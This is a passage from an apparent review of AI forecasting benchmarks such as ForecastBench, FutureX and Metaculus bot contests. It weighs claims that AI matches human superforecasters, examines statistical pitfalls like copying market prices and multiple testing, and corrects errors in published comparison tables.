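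Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, called it clickbait. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its objections concern the study's design, and readers can check them.

Its main criticism is that AI systems improve every few months while the human baseline dates from July 2024. The Institute had already listed this among its caveats, because the statistical link between old and new questions weakens over time. The link is simpler on market questions, where the leaderboard measures both humans and AI systems against the market price. That comparison is fair as long as the market was about as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. Markets may have become harder to beat, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems that now bet on hundreds of markets a week. If so, the comparison is slightly unfair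 to the AI systems.

Human forecasters have changed too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that the best of them already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Superforecasters in a new round would probably do better than they did in 2024, unless the Institute barred them from using AI. A round that allowed AI would compare people using AI with AI alone, which would also be useful but is a different comparison from the 2024 one.

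### One forecaster or a crowd

Another objection, from a reader's comment on Bastani and colleagues, is that the leaderboard compares a single model with the median of a group of people, which is usually more accurate than a typical member. If each superforecaster's probability differs randomly from the group's shared view by about 10 percentage points, this adds 0.1² = 0.01 to an individual's expected Brier score but less than 0.002 to that of the median of eight. Comparing one forecaster with eight could then account for up to 0.008 of GPT-4.5's deficit of 0.020.

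This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so the July comparison was between two groups.

Good Judgment argues that the 2024 study understated how well humans forecast. It says the researchers assigned three superforecasters to each question and about eight answered each one in practice, so each person answered roughly 40 questions. It adds that they had little time and did not work in teams. Good Judgment's own basic projects use at least 16 people per question, who discuss their reasoning and update their forecasts as news arrives. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

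If the July result holds, AI has matched the median of a few superforecasters who worked mostly alone and answered once. ForecastBench has no data on whether AI matches a well-run team, which matters more to someone deciding whether to hire one. For someone who would otherwise ask one expert, or nobody, the superforecaster median is already a high standard.

### Many attempts at the same target

The human baseline is one fixed score, while new AI systems enter every two weeks. One respondent to the Institute's survey, quoted by Good Judgment, warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If 20 systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters and each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above them through luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The true figure would be lower, because systems that answer the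 same questions tend to be lucky together.

ForecastBench's preliminary board lists new systems once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this board. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, which Good Judgment took as a sign that the early lead was noise.

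By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same board. Luck could explain one or two of these, but it is a poor explanation for 17, even allowing for shared questions. The board covers only dataset questions, so the result supports the claim that many systems are better than superforecasters at questions about regularly updated statistics.

### Why market questions matter most

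Both sides of the dispute regard market questions as the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events. In April, Good Judgment stressed the superforecasters' lead on these questions, 80.3 to 75.8. It converted these index scores to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger.

That percentage depends on the constant that ForecastBench adds before calculating the index. With August's higher constant, the same two sets of forecasts would convert to about 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be only about a third larger. The difference of 0.02 is the same in both months, so it is the safer figure to quote.

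By July the order had reversed, and Good Judgment repeated its criticism of the questions. It noted that the Institute's examples included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer these questions. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' lead in April, which was on questions from the same sites.

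### Copying the price

A system can also score well on market questions by repeating the price in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues discovered this when GPT-4.5 stayed at the top for market questions after several newer models were added to the leaderboard. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

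This makes the gap of 0.020 harder to interpret, because half of GPT-4.5's overall score reflected the accuracy of the bettors whose prices it had copied. Bastani and colleagues looked instead at models that hadn't received prices. These were improving on market questions by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as models that had received them.

Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the current leaders were copying market prices too. Dominus partly checked this in August. Among 531 sets of forecasts with enough resolved market questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous submission, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions.

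Agreement with the price doesn't prove that a system copied it, as Dominus points out. On the many questions where the crowd is nearly certain, any sensible forecaster will usually be close to the price. The entrants also don't publish their prompts. The better test is whether a system is more accurate than the price, since it can't achieve that by copying.

### Whether anyone beats the market

Dominus ran this test on all 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, including the superforecasters' median. A negative adjusted score on these questions means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus calculated each forecaster's interval with 2,000 bootstrap samples. It found that 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

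The correction is necessary because, with a 95% interval, 2.5% of forecasters with no edge will appear significantly better than the market by chance. Dominus found 90 forecasters who were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had an edge, about 2.2 (90 × 0.025) would still appear to beat it, and two did.

| Forecaster | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
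|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system of May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters, median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/527. A p-value of 0.004 would pass only if at least 43 forecasters had p-values that low, but the third-lowest was 0.035.

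Dominus argues that these two results should also be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but a weaker one for Cassi. The Institute named Cassi's system in July because it led the board, and many of the questions behind that lead were presumably also in Dominus's August data. A system chosen for its high score on a set of questions will tend to look good when tested on the same questions. New questions that resolve after July would give a fairer test.

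The market price in this analysis is also ten days newer than the price that forecasters received. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A system that copied the supplied price would therefore be about 0.0076 worse than the market on average, and some of the 442 systems that lost to the market may have done little worse than that. When Dominus asked about the choice, the Institute replied that tournament systems have tools, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them.

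Dominus also calculated that the supplied price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index for August. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher, so about three quarters would have done at least as well by submitting the price given in their prompt. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than the price, and Cassi scored 5.67 points more. If Cassi's lead over the price is real, copying the price can't explain it, although its system may well start from the price and adjust it, as some of the superforecasters did.

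Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, starting in November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and it wrote that for one forecast it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test can have covered only about a dozen.

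Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives September 2025 as an example. They put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than one of 92% only if the true chance is above 96%, and a single outcome can't establish that. Good Judgment's long record on such decisions is better evidence for its claim than this example.

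### FutureX's experts and analysts

FutureX's human comparison is much looser. Zeng and colleagues had 40 industry experts answer 300 questions, but the models answered a different set. FutureX doesn't adjust scores for difficulty, and a system's score can move by 10 to 20 points from one week to the next, so a gap of that size between the experts and a model could come entirely from differences in question difficulty.

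Zeng and colleagues also compared models with financial analysts' estimates of companies' earnings. Both sides forecast the same figures, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison. But analysts publish their estimates, and a system with web search can find and repeat them, just as GPT-4.5 repeated market prices. Because a system that matches the analysts may simply have copied them, the informative cases are those where it departed from their estimate and was right. Both comparisons date from 2025 and involve models that newer ones have since replaced.

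### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has run contests between people and AI systems since 2024, and their design avoids several of the problems with ForecastBench's comparison. Metaculus chooses ten professional forecasters for their record on the site, and they answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The professionals can read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots can't see. The contest compares the combined forecast of the professionals with the combined forecast of the ten best bots.

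Metaculus picks those ten bots by their scores on other questions, which the professionals don't answer, so a bot that was lucky in qualifying gets no advantage in the contest. In spring 2026, it used 198 questions to choose the bots and 99 to compare them with the professionals. The 99 consisted of 63 yes-or-no questions, 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice questions.

For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

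100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table shows the average score per question in each season.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
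|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The last interval is calculated from that p-value. In mid-2025, the bots gave the actual outcome, on average, about 18% less probability (in relative terms) than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was 0.3%.

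In July 2026, Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's professionals had been winning "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring season on 2 September, and the summer results followed on 1 December. The professionals led in both seasons, but neither lead is statistically significant.

Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. In Metaculus's individual rankings, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Using a larger group of bots does not close the gap. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Averaging cancels random errors, but it also lets weak bots worsen the combined forecast.

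Metaculus also had to correct for bots that raised their scores without forecasting any better. On numeric questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers. People could hardly do the same because they enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format where this gives no advantage.

Cassi's system, which leads ForecastBench among identified entries, ranked sixth among 173 bots in spring. The ten best were too close together for any to be a clear winner, so the ranking is consistent with Cassi's system being among the best but gives no reason to think it is far ahead.

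People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. That seems right, because luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Earlier in the summer, only two of the spring's ten best humans were in the top ten again.

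Whether bots will now move clearly ahead of people is disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already near the limit. The bots gained almost 19 points against Metaculus's professionals between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but only one point in the season after that. One point is consistent with bots having reached that limit, but it is also well within the noise (p = 0.784). A bot team that was really several points ahead of the professionals could have produced the same summer result.

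## Reading one benchmark against another

Papers that introduce a forecasting benchmark usually include a table of earlier ones, with ticks and crosses showing which features each has. These tables are useful for choosing a benchmark or deciding whether two scores are comparable, but the published ones that cover these four benchmarks contain several mistakes, and the same tick can mean different things.

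### Ticks and crosses in published tables

In their comparison table, Zeng and colleagues list FutureBench as having 42 events from one prediction market and several news sites. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that it has about 30 events, all from Polymarket. The table is right about the sources, because Together AI also wrote questions from the news. Either count may have been right when it was made, since the benchmark added questions every week.

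Karger and colleagues publish a new ForecastBench question set every two weeks, but the table in FutureX lists the benchmark as updating monthly. ForecastBench's questions are yes-or-no, and half of its first question bank came from a single conflict database. In the text of FutureX, however, Zeng and colleagues criticize ForecastBench for relying on prediction markets and asking mostly multiple-choice questions. Their own table lists five databases among ForecastBench's sources.

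In the FutureX paper's comparison table, FutureX gets three ticks for regular updates and for testing many agents, where other benchmarks get one. ForecastBench also updates regularly, with a new question set every two weeks. Zeng and colleagues call FutureX the first comprehensive benchmark for forecasting agents, which may be fair because MIRAI covered only four models. But their table leaves MIRAI out, although Ye and colleagues had used it to test such agents a year earlier.

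The table's main point, that FutureX drew on far more sources than the other benchmarks, would still hold if these mistakes were corrected. However, the FutureX row is out of date, because weekly rounds have shrunk from about 500 events to about 70.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* has a table comparing the same four benchmarks with its own, Prophet Arena. The first two columns correctly show that ForecastBench, FutureBench and FutureX use live events, that MIRAI doesn't, and that only ForecastBench of the four requires probabilities. The "multi-horizon" column is less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* defines a multi-horizon protocol as a schedule of predictions at several times before an event resolves, and ticks this column for MIRAI and ForecastBench. MIRAI fits the definition because its agents forecast the same event with information that ended 1, 7, 30 or 90 days earlier. ForecastBench doesn't, because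 it collects forecasts on each question only once, though for as many as eight dates.

The same paper contradicts itself on how ForecastBench scores forecasts. One section correctly lists it among the benchmarks that use the Brier score, but a later one lists it among studies that ask for a single outcome and count correct answers. The paper also doesn't mark FutureBench as having a "modularized" design, meaning one that separates the search for sources, the forecast and the forecast's value in the market. That is defensible, but a reader could easily conclude that FutureBench can't separate the parts of a system, which Together AI designed it to do.

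In the table that Goel and colleagues made for FutureSim, ForecastBench has a "horizon length" of 1. The column apparently counts the steps an agent takes in one run, since it gives 100,000 for a collection of computer games and 4,000 for FutureSim. It can't be counting days, because ForecastBench has questions about dates up to ten years ahead. The table also marks ForecastBench as reproducible but not Prophet Arena, which is live as well, perhaps because Goel and colleagues describe ForecastBench as a set of static questions. Anyone can rerun one of its old rounds, but the answers may already be in a newer model's training data.

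Wang and colleagues improve on the usual yes-or-no comparison table by allowing "partly" as an answer. They mark ForecastBench as partly open to research by the agent, which fits its split into two leaderboards. They give their own FABench a full tick in every column, including one for choosing questions without knowing the outcomes, but their appendix lists questions that break that rule.

Errors of this sort spread when later papers copy a description without checking it. *Foresight Arena* (May 2026) misattributes ForecastBench to "Zou et al." and uses its 2024 scores as fixed reference points. It concludes that leading models forecast about as well as people without expertise, but the public's median forecast had already fallen to 22nd place on the leaderboard by October 2025. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026), a survey, reports that ForecastBench finds experts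 ahead of the models. That was the 2024 paper's result, and the Forecasting Research Institute had announced probable parity a month before the survey appeared. A live benchmark keeps producing results after its paper is written, so anyone citing it should check the current leaderboard and give its date.

Even simple facts about a live benchmark are hard to establish from other people's papers. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) counts eight sources of ForecastBench questions in July, when the Institute listed nine. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* gives an example question labeled as coming from the betting exchange Kalshi, which is not among those nine. ForecastBench may have added Kalshi in August, or the label may be wrong.

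### The four benchmarks, feature by feature

A few words in each cell prevent most of these misunderstandings.

| Feature | MIRAI | ForecastBench | FutureBench | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live events | No, replays November 2023 | Yes, a new set every two weeks | Yes, while it ran in 2025 | Yes, in weekly rounds |
| Probabilistic answers | No, a list of event codes | Yes, for every question | No, one chosen outcome | No, one option, name or number |
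| Several horizons | 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, in a separate experiment | Up to eight dates for dataset questions, one forecast for market questions | Not by design, mostly within a week | No, everything resolves within a week |
| Open web search | No, a closed database | On the tournament board only | Yes, except government sites | Yes, with any tools |
| Open-ended answers | Partly, any codes from a fixed catalogue | No, with quantile questions planned for autumn 2026 | No | Yes, on Levels 3 and 4 |
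| Human baseline | No | Superforecasters and the public in July 2024, plus market prices | No | 40 experts on other questions, and analysts' estimates |
| Still running | No, the test month never changed | Yes, in late summer 2026 | Apparently not since October 2025 | Yes, in September 2026 |

The row on probabilities describes how each benchmark marks its answers, not what other researchers can do with the questions. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took questions from FutureX, hid everything published after a cutoff date, and had models give a probability for each option, or quantiles for numerical questions. Other teams can therefore add probabilities to FutureX's questions fairly easily, but those scores will not appear on its leaderboard.

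### Whether the benchmarks agree on who forecasts well

If forecasting is a single skill, a system that does well on one benchmark should do well on the others. Checking this directly requires the same systems to answer questions from each benchmark at about the same time, which few studies have done. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports scores for seven systems on FutureX, ForecastBench and the team's Polymarket-Sim, which asks about Polymarket events that resolve the next day. Three of the seven are versions of the team's DeepForecaster.

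| System | ForecastBench, Brier score (lower is better) | Polymarket-Sim, Brier score (lower is better) | FutureX, average of three weeks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.151 (1st) | 0.147 (1st) | 46.5 (4th) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.175 (2nd) | 0.172 (5th) | 53.0 (1st) |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.176 (3rd) | 0.160 (3rd) | 47.4 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 (4th) | 0.205 (6th) | 46.3 (5th) |
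| DeepForecaster before reinforcement learning | 0.192 (5th) | 0.162 (4th) | 44.9 (6th) |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.198 (6th) | 0.221 (7th) | 37.4 (7th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.199 (7th) | 0.153 (2nd) | 51.5 (2nd) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such orders are. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n systems whose places differ by d, it equals

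1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For ForecastBench and FutureX, the squared rank differences add up to 38, so the rank correlation is 1 − 228/336 = 0.32. With seven systems, it would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results are compatible with both moderate agreement and no agreement.

DeepSeek V4 Pro accounts for most of the disagreement, since it came last on ForecastBench and second on FutureX. Without it, the correlation across the other six models would be 0.83. DeepSeek also came second on Polymarket-Sim, which, like ForecastBench, asks for probabilities and uses the Brier score, so a weakness at giving probabilities is unlikely to explain its low rank on ForecastBench. The correlation between ForecastBench and Polymarket-Sim is only 0.29, no higher than between ForecastBench and FutureX, so the shared scoring rule did not produce closer agreement.

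Chance is a likely reason the two benchmarks rank the systems differently. Six of the seven ForecastBench scores, on 229 questions, lie within 0.024 of one another. FutureX rankings of the same seven systems also vary from week to week, with rank correlations of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.86 between the three September rounds. If two rounds of the same benchmark can correlate at only 0.50, a much higher correlation with a different benchmark can't be expected.

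Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. On FutureX's two easier levels, where systems choose from options, the rank correlations with ForecastBench are 0.65 and 0.68, about twice the correlation for the overall score. Open-ended questions, which ForecastBench doesn't have, carry 70% of the weight in the overall score.

The two DeepForecaster models trained with reinforcement learning give a cleaner comparison, because the Shanghai team recorded each model's probabilities on both benchmarks as it worked. At the last recorded state on 53 Level 1 questions from FutureX, the GRPO version had a Brier score of 0.116 and the PPO version 0.133. On ForecastBench the order was reversed, with GRPO at 0.183 and PPO at 0.160. Both versions began as the same model and were scored by the same rule, so the reversal must come from the questions or from chance.

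*ForeDreamer* (2026) compares nine ways of handling the evidence an agent collects, including several programs that manage its memory. It scores them by Brier score on Prophet Arena and by accuracy on 208 old FutureX questions. Its own method came first on both benchmarks with either of two small models, Qwen3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano. The order of the other methods differed widely between the two benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-Flash, for example, the memory program LightMem was second on Prophet Arena and last on FutureX. The rank correlation between the benchmarks is 0.10 for that model and −0.03 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

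The difference in rankings is weaker evidence that the benchmarks disagree than it appears. An accuracy of about a third on 208 questions has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and seven of the nine methods scored between 32.6% and 35.0% with Qwen3.5-Flash. When systems are about equally good, two benchmarks are likely to rank them differently by chance. The result still shows the risk of choosing between two similar designs based on one benchmark.

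### Forecasting and general ability

Comparing these benchmarks with tests that don't involve forecasting is another way to find out what they measure. In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared models' Brier scores with their general chat ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. The correlation was −0.68, negative because lower Brier scores are better. Chat ratings therefore accounted for about 46% of the variation in forecasting scores (0.68² = 0.46).

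The models in that comparison ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation more likely. Among five leading models with nearly equal ratings, the ratings would be much less useful for telling which one forecasts best.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and an artificial world, the strategy game Freeciv, in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts later outcomes, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The researchers have already played the game to the end, so they can score the forecasts at once. The nine models in the main comparison answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so their forecasting errors were not mainly due to misreading the report.

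Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.68. Their correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks, was about the same, at 0.48. If models had a distinct forecasting skill that mattered in both the game and the real world, one would expect the correlation with ForecastBench to be clearly higher. But forecasting real statistics may require different knowledge from forecasting imaginary civilisations, and noise in both scores lowers the correlation.

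Lee and colleagues also found that the form of the answer changes the ranking even when everything else stays the same. On yes-or-no questions about the games, GPT-5.1 was the best of the nine models and Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst. On questions answered with quantiles of a number, o3 was the best and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst. This result makes it more plausible that part of the disagreement between ForecastBench and FutureX comes from FutureX's open-ended questions.

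General ability is also a weak predictor of how much a model gains from searching. Wang and colleagues tested eight models and found that the improvement from searching had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy without tools, but 0.83 with the number of pages a model read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points on the Brier Index. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and caught up with the leaders. A ranking of models without tools, such as ForecastBench's baseline board, may therefore be a poor guide to their order on FutureX.

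### Three claims and how to read them

"First on FutureX" can refer to a weekly round, the eight-week board or the 2025 ranking that Grok-4 led, so several systems can truthfully claim it at the same time. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, the eight-week board includes only agent frameworks, so a plain model can't appear there. In 2026, the software company H2O.ai announced that its Super Agent had topped the FutureX leaderboard. The Shanghai team's FutureGPTv1 won a weekly round that spring and led the eight-week board in June.

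Some teams also report FutureX results obtained outside its official evaluation. *ForeDreamer* reports 41.1% "on FutureX", but this is the share of old questions answered correctly, without the official difficulty weights, so it is not equivalent to 41.1 points on the weekly board. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* has the same problem with its numerical questions and warns readers not to compare those results with the official ones. The Shanghai team could more usefully claim that FutureGPTv1 had the highest rating of the nine agent frameworks listed on 17 June 2026.

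Suppose a system scores 56 on FutureX, where higher is better, and has a Brier score of 0.10 on ForecastBench, where lower is better. Converting the Brier score to the Brier Index gives 68.4, but this still isn't directly comparable with 56 because the two scales have different baselines. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 50 on the Brier Index, while random guessing on FutureX gives an overall score of only about 8.

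Systems with very different abilities can also score 56. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 in the first September round of 2026, with 95, 74, 41 and 50 on the four levels. A system with 100, 100, 60 and 20 would score 56 but be far better at choosing between options and far worse at predicting numbers. The rank of a 56 also depends on the week. It would have come fourth among the Shanghai team's nine systems in that round and first, by nine points, in the next.

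The meaning of the 0.10 depends on which questions it covers and whether it is adjusted for difficulty. An adjusted 0.101 was the best score of any model in October 2025. On market questions alone, an unadjusted 0.10 would be unimpressive, because repeating the supplied crowd price scored 0.084 in August 2026. On the 229 questions in the table above, the best of the seven systems scored 0.151. The only sound way to relate the two numbers is through other systems that took part in the same FutureX week and the same ForecastBench round. If the new system beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin in both, it is probably the better forecaster.

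The abstract of *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports that DeepForecaster-PPO had "the best Brier score on both ForecastBench and Polymarket-Sim" among the agents its team evaluated. That comparison does not show that the model leads ForecastBench. ForecastBench accepts at most three entries from one email address, and the team submitted two other models. The team ran the PPO version itself, before the deadline, and scored the answers with the official outcomes. The comparison leaves out GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which finished too late, and the specialised systems at the top of the tournament board. GPT-5.5 ran at its medium reasoning setting.

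The result also covers only short horizons, because all the questions had resolved within weeks. Within those limits it is impressive, because DeepForecaster-PPO has 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion. If the two models' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.2, the lead of 0.024 is nearly twice its standard error. DeepForecaster-PPO was only fourth of seven on FutureX, so its training may have helped it more with yes-or-no probabilities than with the rankings and numbers that FutureX also requires.
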